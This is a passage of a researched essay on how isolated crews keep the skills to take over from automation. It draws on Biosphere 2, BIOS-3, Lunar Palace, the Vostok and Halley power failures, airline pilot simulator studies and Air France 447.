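Most of the missing oxygen was now in the concrete. People following the project had asked MacCallum about machines that extract oxygen from carbon dioxide, but he replied that there was too little carbon dioxide. In summer it made up only 0.12 per cent of the air, while oxygen was falling by 0.26 percentage points a month. Converting all the carbon dioxide would have replaced about two weeks' losses and left none for the crops.

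Oxygen therefore had to come from outside. The project's managers decided to pump it in after the resident physician, Roy Walford, became unable to do simple arithmetic, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. By 27 January the oxygen level was back to about 17.5 per cent.

The habitat recovered before anyone had confirmed a diagnosis, but only because someone could deliver tonnes of oxygen. Raising the oxygen level by one percentage point took about two tonnes. For the same protection, a remote settlement would need a very large reserve or a way to make oxygen from something other than its own air, such as water.

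Leaks can also hide a fault when a habitat is tested on Earth. Biosphere 2 leaked less than 10 per cent of its air a year. Nelson and colleagues calculated that in a much leakier building, outside air would have topped up the oxygen and obscured the loss. The fault could then have remained undiscovered when the same design was used on the Moon, where leaks let no air in.

### Three people and a room of algae

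BIOS-3 was much smaller and simpler than Biosphere 2. Researchers in Krasnoyarsk built it underground in 1972 from welded steel, with 315 cubic metres of space divided into four equal compartments. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) describes the layout. The crew's compartment had three bedrooms, a kitchen, a control room and a work area for making repairs, taking measurements and purifying air and water. Another held tanks of *Chlorella*, a single-celled alga, which could renew the air for at least three people. Wheat and vegetables grew under powerful lamps in the other two.

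Even in a habitat as small as BIOS-3, the researchers changed the crew when they changed the living system it depended on. Two men and a woman moved in for a six-month experiment in the winter of 1972 to 1973. For the first two months they kept the algae room shut, and the crops supplied their oxygen and about a fifth of their calories. They then closed one of the crop chambers and opened the algae room, and an algae specialist replaced the crew's agronomist. The agronomist returned for the last two months, when the crew grew vegetables.

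Later crews stayed for four months in 1976–77 and five months in 1983–84. The Institute of Biophysics, which runs the facility, counts ten crewed closures, but Salisbury and colleagues treat only these three as full-scale experiments.

Everyone who went in had helped to build the system and work with it, had taken part in decisions to change the experimental programme, and had detailed training in the individual components. It would be hard to design a better safeguard against residents never learning the skills they need. Most communities could use it only for their first residents, though, because later ones would inherit a habitat that somebody else had built.

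The designers thought crew control was essential. Gitelson and Okladnikov (1997) wrote in *Human Functions in a Biological Life Support System* that self-sustained operation requires a human to control every process. Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008) explained in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems* that a small closed ecosystem has too few species and too little spare material to balance itself as the Earth does.

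They also reported that equipment, rather than living things, had caused every failure in many years of work. A culture of algae can regrow from one surviving cell, but a broken pump has to be repaired. If they are right, residents of a habitat like this need to be mechanics at least as much as gardeners. However, the designers were assessing their own system, and their longest run lasted six months.

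The crew did not control everything. Power came from a hydroelectric plant about 30 kilometres away. Staff could change the lamps from outside, doctors monitored the residents around the clock, and samples went out through small airlocks for analysis. People could also escape from each compartment through an outside door within 20 seconds, though nobody ever needed to.

During the second experiment, chemical analysis showed that the amounts of nickel, aluminium, chromium and lead in the plants and their nutrient solutions had risen ten- to twentyfold. The metals came from solder, new steel, a water filter and the catalyst in an air purifier. They never reached harmful levels, and the plants seemed to grow normally. The researchers changed the materials before the third experiment, and the build-up did not recur.

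### Staged failures in Lunar Palace

Chinese researchers later ran a longer experiment in a more modern habitat. For 370 days in 2017 and 2018, two groups of four volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed 500-cubic-metre laboratory at Beihang University in Beijing. The first group stayed for 60 days, the second for 200, and the first then returned for the remaining 110. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the system would remain stable over a long period and through crew changes. At each change, the two groups spent seven hours inside together to hand over the work, so eight people shared an air supply meant for four.

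Volunteers controlled the whole facility from one of its cabins, according to China Daily. They looked after the crops, harvested food and maintained the waste-treatment equipment, while sensors measured the air and a control system logged the readings. When carbon dioxide levels drifted, the team could change how long the lamps ran each day or how fast the waste fermented. Published accounts do not separate human adjustments from automatic ones, so it is unclear how much manual control the volunteers practised.

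The air stayed much closer to normal than in Biosphere 2. Oxygen remained between 20.1 and 21.5 per cent all year, and the system recycled all of its oxygen and water and 98 per cent of its material overall.

Some of the failures were deliberate. In the last month the experimenters cut the power three times, for two, three and four hours. The plants could not photosynthesise in the dark, and carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 ppm an hour. Four people's breathing would have added about 190 ppm an hour, and plants and microbes presumably produced most of the rest. The level stayed below 1,800 ppm and returned to normal within 12 to 24 hours after the power came back. Earlier in the year they had also deliberately stunted the wheat, and the system recovered from that too.

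These power cuts tested the habitat more than its residents. Each cut lasted a planned time and was meant to measure how the air changed and recovered, which did not require anyone to find or repair a fault. At the observed rate, carbon dioxide would have taken about 11 hours without power to pass NASA's limit of 0.4 per cent.

The volunteers also dealt with real problems. Beihang University mentions equipment trouble during the year, and *Reliability and lifetime estimation of bioregenerative life support system* (2023) used the number and timing of each unit's failures to estimate how long such a system would last. A study of who repaired those units, and how quickly, would reveal more about manual takeover than the staged power cuts do.

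### Why practice did not solve the oxygen problem

The residents of Biosphere 2 learned to manage carbon dioxide by doing it, as Bainbridge would have expected. They could prune plants, lower the temperature or run the scrubber, then check the readings over the next day or two. Carbon dioxide levels responded quickly because the gas stayed in the air for about four days on average, compared with about three years in Earth's atmosphere.

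The crew had little chance to learn about oxygen loss by trial and error, because oxygen fell slowly for more than a year despite all their work. Finding the cause required skills that someone can lack and still be very good at running a habitat: noticing that two measurements were inconsistent, listing the places where carbon could have gone, and testing them in a laboratory.

MacCallum, one of the residents, understood the chemistry well and had one of the right theories a year before the answer appeared in print. The support team had access to outside laboratories but had not solved the problem either. More drills for the residents would have made no difference. A list of every material in the building that could react with the air might have helped, and the metal contamination in BIOS-3 suggests the same precaution. A larger oxygen reserve would also have helped, because a reserve gives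 people time to respond whatever the cause of the loss.

If a community let an AI make the daily adjustments to the air, residents would lose the practice that kept these crews competent. Making the adjustments themselves would preserve that competence, but would not equip them for a fault like the missing oxygen. They would still need outside experts for such faults, as the space station's crew do, or some substitute.

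Researchers never put a similar crew in the same building and let software do the work, so none of these habitats can be compared directly with an automated one. The residents were also unusually committed, and none stayed for more than two years. Their experience makes it plausible that daily work preserves operating skill, but it cannot show how much skill a less involved community would lose.

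### Repairing the air while breathing it

Walford's trouble with arithmetic suggests that a life support fault can also impair the people who have to repair it, because they breathe the air it supplies. If they become slower or less accurate, the repair takes longer when time is already limited. Suppose a repair takes three days at full speed. If bad air slows the crew by a third after the first day, the repair will take four days. In the 400-cubic-metre room described earlier, a crew of four would then finish half a day after carbon dioxide had passed 2 per cent, instead of half a day before.

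The evidence on low oxygen in Biosphere 2 is striking but informal. Residents had headaches and fatigue as well as Walford's difficulty with sums. They were also underfed, tired of one another and breathing extra carbon dioxide, any of which might have affected them. But Nelson describes "a stunning physiological revival" when they opened a door in January 1993 and breathed air with its oxygen restored. The quick recovery suggests that lack of oxygen was the main cause, because the residents were still underfed and tired of one another.

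Milder oxygen shortages may also put skills at risk. In September 1992, when oxygen in Biosphere 2 was at 16 per cent, the air was equivalent to that at about 3,300 metres, slightly higher than Concordia station in Antarctica. In the docking experiments, a shortage of oxygen worsened the loss of piloting skill. Medical tests in Biosphere 2 had not yet shown any rise in red blood cells, an early sign of adaptation, so the residents might not have learned from those tests that their skills were at risk.

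Researchers disagree more about carbon dioxide.

| Setting | Carbon dioxide | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | typically 0.3 to 0.7% | headaches, poor sleep and sluggish thinking from about 0.37% |
| Biosphere 2, January 1993 | 0.35% | headaches and fatigue, with oxygen also low |
| BIOS-3, second experiment | 0.5% to just over 2% | no decline in health |
| Lunar Palace, whole run | 0.02 to 0.41%, average 0.12% | no significant change in health |

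In *Carbon Dioxide as a Multisystem Threat in Long Duration Spaceflight*, Evans (2025) reports that astronauts' complaints begin when carbon dioxide reaches about 2.8 mmHg, or 0.37 per cent, and worries about their performance in emergencies. Evans cites a finding that the risk of a headache doubles with every additional 1 mmHg. That rule cannot extend to the roughly 15 mmHg reached in BIOS-3, because ten more doublings from the top of the space station's usual range would mean that everyone had a constant headache. Salisbury and colleagues instead wrote that people "easily tolerate" more carbon dioxide than is best for plants, although they thought that a habitat should ideally stay below 1 per cent. MacCallum believed that health problems began at about that level.

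Weightlessness may explain part of the gap. It shifts fluid towards the head, where carbon dioxide also widens the blood vessels. It also stops warm air from rising, so exhaled air can linger around an astronaut's face, and the astronaut may breathe in more carbon dioxide than a wall sensor records. If this is right, people in a settlement with gravity should tolerate a given reading better than station crews do.

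Doctors and psychologists in Krasnoyarsk found the residents healthy and normal, but someone can pass a medical examination and still be slow to trace an unfamiliar fault. The astronauts' reports are more relevant to repair work, but they mostly describe how people felt. In the NASA report *Characterization of How CO2 Level May Impact Crew Performance*, Beard (2020) concluded that raised carbon dioxide could make a crew worse at responding to malfunctions, but acknowledged that its effects on performance are "not well established".

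A community could take precautions before researchers settle this. It could keep breathing equipment with its own air supply for the person making repairs, and a separate room with clean air where others can diagnose the problem. Residents could also take a short arithmetic or reaction test every day, so they have a normal score for comparison when the air begins to change. In Biosphere 2, the crew's own doctor struggled with arithmetic, and managers outside, who were breathing normal air, ordered the oxygen.

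## Two Antarctic stations that lost power in winter

On 12 April 1982, fire destroyed the power plant at Vostok, a Soviet station deep inside Antarctica. The generators at Britain's Halley VI station stopped on 30 July 2014. Unlike the managers of Biosphere 2, who had oxygen delivered when it ran low, neither crew could get supplies, so both had to restore heat and power with what was already on site. Popular accounts make the recovery at Vostok sound more improvised than it was.

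### The fire at Vostok

Vostok stands 3,488 metres above sea level and about 1,400 kilometres from the coastal base that then supplied it. From late February to mid-November, cold normally prevents aircraft and tractors from reaching the station. In 1982 one powerhouse supplied its light, its hot-water heating and the electricity that melted snow for drinking. The standby generators and the batteries for starting them were in the same building.

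Between three and four in the morning, a mechanic woke to the smell of smoke and found a corner of the powerhouse on fire. The fire hose and its pump were inside, and smoke drove back the men who tried to reach them. The head of the power plant, Alexei Karpenko, shut down the generators but never got out. The winter's diesel was in tanks about 15 metres away, but the wind was blowing the other way and the fuel had thickened in the cold. One man tore the insulation off a connecting pipe so the flames could not spread along it.

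Men who wintered at the station remember the engine that the survivors restarted as a 16-kilowatt generator that the previous year's crew had prepared for a power failure. In 1981 a power cut of about two minutes had stopped the drill 1,600 metres down, and another 10 or 15 minutes might have frozen it into the ice. The drillers and mechanics therefore connected the small engine to the station's heating to keep it warm and fitted a battery starter. They never needed it that winter. In the usual English version, told in The Conversation's *Building a telescope in the coldest place on Earth*, the survivors remembered a worn-out engine from an ice-drilling project and got it running again. Gateway to Russia's *How do Russians survive in extreme polar conditions?* also says that this engine was out of service.

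Boris Moiseev, who led the drilling team, had this generator running while the powerhouse was still burning. Its cooling had depended on the station's heating pipes, so he and a mechanic, Sergei Kuznetsov, connected it by hose to an empty barrel and planned to add snow if the engine overheated. Others thawed a frozen coil of cable with torches and ran it to the radio hut. The radio operator recalled sending the news at about two that afternoon, but *Astakhov Pyotr Georgievich*, a Russian biography of the station chief, dates the first message to the evening of 13 April. Moments after the operator sent the news, the engine died because an old clamp on the fuel hose had cracked, and Kuznetsov bound the hose with wire.

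The men drained the heating pipes before they could burst, moved into a few rooms and built diesel stoves. They made candles from paraffin and asbestos cord. According to Gateway to Russia, the temperature was 25 to 30 °C beside a stove and 0 °C two metres away.

A second generator came from the station's dump. According to The Conversation, mechanics who had wintered at Vostok remembered where a scrapped engine lay buried in snow, and the crew spent two months restoring it. In the Russian recollections, officials in Leningrad consulted the previous head of the powerhouse, who remembered a 20-kilowatt set on a platform at the dump, about 70 metres from the drilling hut. The crew warmed a heavy tractor for a day to fetch it, and started the tractor with bottled gas because the batteries had burned. The tractor stalled 15 metres short of the hut, so they put up a canvas shelter around the generator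 and ran it there. In the recollections, this comes before the description of the bathhouse, which the crew had ready by 1 May. That order suggests the work took weeks rather than two months.

A tractor train brought new generators to Vostok after 227 days, in late November. The sources disagree about the fire and the number of survivors. The Conversation reports 19 survivors and a 15-minute fire, while the Russian accounts report 20 survivors and say that the fuel burned for two days. Meduza's *Trouble at the Vostok Station* (2020) says that a short circuit destroyed one generator, but participants lost the whole powerhouse and considered the cause unexplained.

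The disagreement over the drilling engine matters most for judging how recoverable the power loss was. If the Russian recollections are right, the crew had a warm, tested standby in a separate building because a brief power cut had frightened their predecessors. If automation had switched generators without interrupting the power, nobody would have had that warning.

### Nineteen hours at Halley

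Halley VI was two years old when it lost power. Its design brief, quoted in Ingenia's *Built to Last*, was for a station that "reduces the survival effort on station". CIBSE Journal, a magazine for building engineers, explains that Halley used its generators' waste heat to warm the building and melt snow. This saved fuel but made heat and power depend on each other. In July 2014 coolant leaked from the main heating pipe, and the generators overheated and shut down, according to official statements collected in *The Great Power Down* (2014) on Z-fids, a site about Halley's history.

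Power failed at 13:25, when the air outside was −56 °C. The temperature inside the main building fell below −20 °C, and the cold badly damaged the heating and plumbing. The 13 residents restored minimal power after 19 hours and full power four days later. Managers at the British Antarctic Survey, which runs the station, reported these times in proceedings published by COMNAP (2017), the council of national Antarctic programmes.

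A building without heat cools roughly as

T = T₀ + (T₁ − T₀) × e^(−t ÷ τ),

where T₀ is the outside temperature, T₁ the starting temperature inside, t the time since the heating stopped, and τ a constant that rises with better insulation and a heavier building. If Halley started at 20 °C and took the full 19 hours to reach −20 °C, τ was about 25 hours, and the rooms would have reached freezing point after about eight. The managers do not say when the temperature passed −20 °C, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the plumbing had a time margin of hours, which the crew missed. The people had much longer. They had warm clothes, other ways to cook and a second building with its own heat and power, according to TheBlaze's *Team Living on Antarctica Lost Power for 19 Hours* (2014).

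The generators were running again, but the leaking pipe was beyond repair, so the crew drained the heating system and used electricity to heat the living quarters. To save power for this, they stopped all research except weather observations. Nearly six weeks after the failure, the station's chef wrote that the rest of the base was "babysitting generators 24/7". Halley did not return to full capacity until November.

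Halley's crew had made the opposite choice after an earlier power failure, cutting the heating to keep the science going. In *Halley Bay*, the tractor mechanic Sykes recalls that an oil pipe broke in 1967 and ruined one of the old base's three generators. The original plan had been to run one, keep one on standby and service the third. But the huts were breaking up under the ice and losing heat, so demand had risen until two had to run all the time. The breakdown therefore left no spare, and with the heating cut, Sykes's bunkroom fell to −19 °C. The residents had coal stoves, and a half-built new base stood about a mile away.

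### What an automated habitat would still have

The 1982 and 2014 recoveries relied on much the same resources. The last column of the table is a judgement about a habitat where AI and robots maintain the machinery.

| Resource | Vostok, 1982 | Halley, 2014 | Habitat run by AI and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can repair machinery | A driller, mechanics and an electrician | Technicians for generators, vehicles and building services | Probably few, unless the community trains them |
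| Equipment simple enough to repair | An engine cooled with a barrel and hose | Generators that restarted, but a pipe beyond repair | Only if designers insist on it |
| Spare machines | One warm standby and one scrapped set | A second building with its own power | Yes, if they are kept apart from the main plant |
| Shelter | A few rooms with diesel stoves | The second building | Yes, but in space it must also hold air |
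| Outside help | The location of old generators | Technical advice by satellite | Yes, if the radio has its own power |
| Time | Food and fuel until November | Months of supplies | Depends on stores and air |

Repair skill is the resource most at risk. Vostok's power crew had lost a mechanic to altitude sickness before the fire killed its chief. Moiseev could fill the gap because he had looked after his own engine as part of his drilling work. Halley's 13 people still included a generator mechanic, a vehicle mechanic, and a heating and plumbing technician. In a habitat where robots do such work, residents would have no everyday reason to learn it. Vostok's crews also retain experience because people return. Martyanov (2013), of the Russian Antarctic Expedition, writes that at least half of every new party has worked there before.

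A robot that needed no air might have reached the hose at Vostok through the smoke, and an AI with a full inventory could have listed every old generator immediately, without anyone having to find a former resident in Leningrad. But both would need a power source that survived the main failure. The batteries had burned with the powerhouse, so the crew had to start their tractor with bottled gas. A robot that charged in the powerhouse would have had nowhere to recharge.

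Designers have more control over whether people can repair the equipment. CIBSE Journal reports that the British Antarctic Survey wants machinery to be reliable, fixable and backed up, and that staff in Cambridge can spot a fault remotely and a mechanic on site can fix it. The Survey's newer fuel-injection engines save fuel but need more spare parts and training. Residents of a habitat could use the more efficient engine every day and keep a simpler one that they can start and repair by hand.

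The simple engine would need its own warm place. Starting a generator from cold at Halley's winter temperatures would damage it, so staff keep the standby heated. At Vostok in 1960, extreme cold cracked the base of the main generator, according to the newspaper report *Russian Antarctic Station Records 191-Degree Frost*. AARI's *Science and Projects* describes a design for a new Vostok station that places two backup generators away from the main building, so a fire like the one in 1982 should not destroy everything at once.

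### Failures without a recovery

People tell these stories partly because the crews survived. At Vostok, a change of wind might have set fire to the fuel and left no survivors to describe what the crew did with the barrel and the wire. Even without that bias, three cases are too few to show that crews usually recover. If crews recovered from such failures only 37 per cent of the time, three successes in a row would still happen about once in 20.

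Brazil's Comandante Ferraz station, on an island off the Antarctic Peninsula, did not recover from a fire that broke out in its generator room in February 2012, killed two people and destroyed about 70 per cent of the station. It was still summer, and a Chilean base picked up the distress call about 40 minutes after the fire started. Vostok's crew took at least ten hours to send their first message. Kallis writes in *Maailma külmarekordil on juubel*, an article on Vostok's cold, that fires have struck at least three Antarctic stations and that help always arrived. But no one could have reached Vostok's crew, because the station has no transport link in midwinter.

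Managers also prevent some disasters by leaving a station empty, and these cases never appear among the recoveries. Vostok, for example, has closed for three winters because vehicle trouble left it without enough fuel, but residents of a settlement could not leave if they had no other home.

### Halley with nobody there

An electrician at Halley told Teller, in *Halley VI*, that in winter "you might as well be on Mars." The station housed one of the Soyuz simulators used in the SIMSKILL docking experiment. Since 2017, cracks in the ice shelf have kept people away in winter, so the British Antarctic Survey built a power supply that could run unattended to keep its scientific records going.

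A small gas turbine has powered the instruments through the winter since 2019. BBGA's *Engineers successfully automate science from remote Antarctic station*, a release from that first winter, reports that the turbine was housed in a heated container, had refuelled itself 81 times by late June, and supplied about 9 of its possible 30 kilowatts. It needs servicing about every 8,000 hours, according to British Antarctic Survey's *Halley Automation* (2023). A 280-day winter is 6,720 hours, so the turbine can run from one summer visit to the next without a mechanic.

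This is good evidence that a simple, lightly loaded machine can run for months without human help, but weaker evidence that people could safely depend on one. The turbine does not have to heat bedrooms or melt snow for drinking water, and it burns between a tenth and a quarter of the fuel that a wintering crew would need, depending on which of the Survey's figures is used. In 2023 a standby turbine was still only planned. If the turbine stops, scientists lose data until summer, whereas a crew living there would risk frozen pipes within hours.

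British Antarctic Survey's *The challenges of maintaining a meteorology program on a floating ice shelf* says that weather-balloon launches could not be automated for a whole winter. Engineers return each summer to service the equipment, so the unattended station relies on skilled workers who live elsewhere. An isolated community would need such engineers among its own residents, and would have to give them enough work on the machinery to stay competent.

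## Airline pilots and the skills that autopilots leave unused

Researchers have probably tested airline pilots more closely than any other workers who supervise automation. Most pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend years watching an autopilot do it, yet they may have to take back the controls within seconds. The laboratory crews who ran simulated life support had only a few hours with their automation, so pilots are better evidence of how years of supervising a machine affect a skill.

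### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator with different automatic systems switched off. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one point to the next.

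The pilots flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), then by hand from the basic instruments alone. In a separate test they navigated without the computer, using charts and radio beacons. Finally, the experimenters secretly disabled the instrument-failure warnings and gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and heading indicator and false airspeed readings. A second pilot, working with the experimenters, did routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

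| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival, by hand from basic instruments | 1 of 48 |
| Keep within 300 feet of the assigned altitude, same conditions | 5 of 48 |
| Keep within 10 knots of the assigned speed, same conditions | 7 of 48 (4 of 48 on autopilot) |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
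| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Check a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 |
| Check a faulty heading indicator against the others | 6 of 16 |

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. The few who strayed from the approach path noticed quickly and abandoned the landing. The pilots did worst at controlling speed after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

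The pilots did worse at navigation, and only one of the 16 completed that test without a significant error. They could still operate the beacon equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud.

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong when an instrument failed, but they often did not check it against the others. All five who did not check the altimeter went off their assigned altitude. False airspeed readings brought 15 of the 16 pilots close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times.

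Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots navigated before they relied on computers, so some errors may reflect a hard task rather than a faded skill. They describe an older experiment that helps address this problem. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that they had trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their thinking skills, including memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly.

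### Why thinking skills may fade faster

Pilots practise steering and scanning their instruments until both take little conscious thought, and skills learned that thoroughly tend to last. Navigation requires fresh thought on every flight. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot flying without automation has to build a mental picture of the flight, "rely on it, and update it." Feedback probably matters too, because a steering error shows on the instruments almost at once, but a pilot who misreads the route may not find out for several minutes.

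Automation also gives pilots less reason to follow the flight. About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots what sort of thing they were thinking about. Their thoughts had wandered from the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (0.76).

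Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the automation let their thinking skills decay. That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.56 among 16 people is weak evidence for it, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who daydream in the simulator may also perform worse because they are less careful there, not because their skills have decayed.

The difference could also come from practice rather than the type of skill. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay sharp, but none practised navigating by beacons. Practice cannot be the whole explanation, because only two pilots ever practised with the flight director off as well, and most still flew acceptably without it. The same contrast also appeared when nobody practised anything, both in the 1971 experiment and in the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues.

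### A gusty approach to Munich

In a larger study, *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that skill at flying by hand fades too. They tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had chosen at random, which matters because confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer. In the previous month, short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each and long-haul pilots two to four.

*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the task in more detail. The pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich in rain and gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. Eight minutes before touchdown, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to follow the radio guidance to the runway by hand. In the most demanding part of the approach, long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far from the ideal path as short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted accuracy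 better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

Most of these errors were well within the legal limit. In an earlier paper from the same group, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limit, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers, although the captains had more than four times as many flying hours.

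The pilots differed in aircraft type as well as practice, which makes the effect of practice harder to isolate. Short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320, and long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is over four times heavier. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the researchers accept that pilots cannot fly them identically. Their case for practice is stronger because Ebbatson had already found that manual skill depended more on flying in recent weeks than on total career hours.

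The 747 and Airbus studies are easy to reconcile because they measured different sizes of error. Casner and colleagues counted an approach as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured even small deviations, so they could detect a decline that Casner's method would have missed, but they did not test navigation or diagnosis. Together, the results suggest that a pilot who seldom flies by hand becomes less precise but can usually still land, while thinking skills may decline enough to cause serious mistakes.

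Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reports that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline licence when they flew basic manoeuvres without automation. They had also overrated their own skills. A habitat's managers would therefore learn little by asking residents whether they could still run the air supply by hand.

### Air France 447

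On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the July 2012 final report by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

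| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed reading is correct again, but the aircraft has lost about 50 knots in a steep climb |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot selects full thrust but keeps pulling the nose up |
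| About 1 minute 35 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

The crew had much less time than those four minutes to respond. In less than one minute, the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly normally. After about two minutes, in BEA's view, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

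At the start, the aircraft would have stayed in nearly level flight without the autopilot if the pilot had made only moderate corrections to keep the wings level. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but crews in earlier incidents had often failed to apply it too and still stayed close to their flight path. After the brief instrument fault, the pilot pulled sharply and persistently on the controls, which caused the stall.

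### Lost skill, surprise or confusing displays?

The co-pilots had flown little by hand recently. The one at the controls had made one landing in the previous 30 days and the other had made two, much like the long-haul pilots in the Munich study. But landings give no practice in handling an aircraft at 35,000 feet, where the air is thin and the margin before a stall is small. BEA found that neither man had trained for this. They had practiced stalls only at low altitude, with a warning they expected. The handling skill they lacked was therefore mainly one they had never learned.

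BEA thought any crew would have been surprised when the autopilot disconnected. It was night, the air was turbulent, and the pilot flying was already worried about the weather ahead. Surprise explains his first abrupt movement fairly well, but it explains less convincingly why he kept pulling back on the stick. BEA offered several possible reasons, including his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud and a fear of flying too fast.

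The displays made diagnosis harder. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no message about it appeared. The flight director kept disappearing and returning, and at times it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

The stall warning later became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning returned, but it stopped again when he raised the nose. BEA found at least two occasions when he seemed to react to the warning by pulling back.

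The BEA did not say how much each cause contributed. The lack of training probably mattered most in the first minute, and after that the displays probably did more to prevent a recovery. In the 747 simulator, 14 of 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, which suggests that experienced pilots usually keep this basic response. But those pilots knew they were in an experiment, and their warning did not stop when they did the wrong thing.

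### Rules, advice and reluctance

Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the probes, and the first aircraft received new ones two days before the crash. BEA wrote that "manual aeroplane handling cannot be improvised" and recommended that European regulators require regular practice in recognising and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. A working group of government and industry recommended much the same later that year. In 2016 government inspectors found that the FAA did not know how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether airlines were following its advice.

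American airline pilots must also have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The rule is easy to check, but a pilot could satisfy it without ever navigating by hand or tracing an instrument failure, the skills that suffered most in the 747 simulator.

Airlines vary in how much manual flying they allow, and pilots do not always fly manually when they are allowed to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid it because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. A community could create the same problem if it logged every imperfect manual adjustment to its air supply as an incident, because residents would soon learn to avoid adjusting it by hand.

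There is little evidence that practice rules work. The Munich results suggest that frequent flying helps, but the researchers compared different pilots rather than giving some of them extra practice. Among the 16 pilots in the 747 study, reported practice at hand flying had no significant link with performance during arrival or approach, though a sample that small could easily miss one. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspected that the pilots' training had covered only a few familiar faults.

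Simulator sessions alone may not be enough either. The long-haul captains in the earlier Airbus study had four simulator events a year, about as many as the Antarctic residents whose docking became unreliable. However, the captains' last two sessions had concentrated on decisions, whereas the first officers had practised manual flying, which may explain part of the gap.

Pilots may not need an expensive simulator to practise thinking skills. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that ordinary computer programs can help maintain them. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, for example by working out the next step themselves. However, they doubt that people can keep this up with a system that seldom fails.

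The 747 pilots had all trained thoroughly on basic instruments, and Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if airlines reduce that training. Friedrich (2021) repeats an older concern that pilots who start out on highly automated aircraft may never develop extensive manual skills. This is Bainbridge's point about generations, and the problem would arise sooner in a settlement where children grew up with the automation.

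### Safer flying with weaker skills

Flying became much safer during the decades when airlines automated their cockpits. *Pilot Handling Skills* attributes part of this improvement to automation, because it reduces pilots' workload and gives them more time to make decisions. Better engines, weather information and training also helped.

Safety can improve even while skills decline. Suppose automation reduces the rate of dangerous events from a to b, but the chance that a crew mishandles one rises from p to q. Flying is still safer if

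b × q < a × p.

If automation prevented nine out of ten dangerous events, flying would still be safer than before even if crews became almost ten times as likely to mishandle the rest. Skill loss is therefore a reason to keep people in practice, but rarely a reason to give up the automation.

An isolated community would have to do this calculation without several advantages airlines have. Pilots get regular simulator checks, and an airline can replace one who fails. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can tell thousands of other crews what went wrong. A lone settlement might not survive long enough to learn from its first failed takeover.

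The timescales differ too. A pilot has to keep an aircraft under control only until it lands, usually within hours, while residents might have to run their air supply by hand for months. They would improve with practice if they survived the early period. Many life support faults also develop slowly enough for people to recover from their surprise and think. For those faults, finding the cause matters more than precise manual control, and the 747 study suggests that fault-finding is the skill more likely to have faded.

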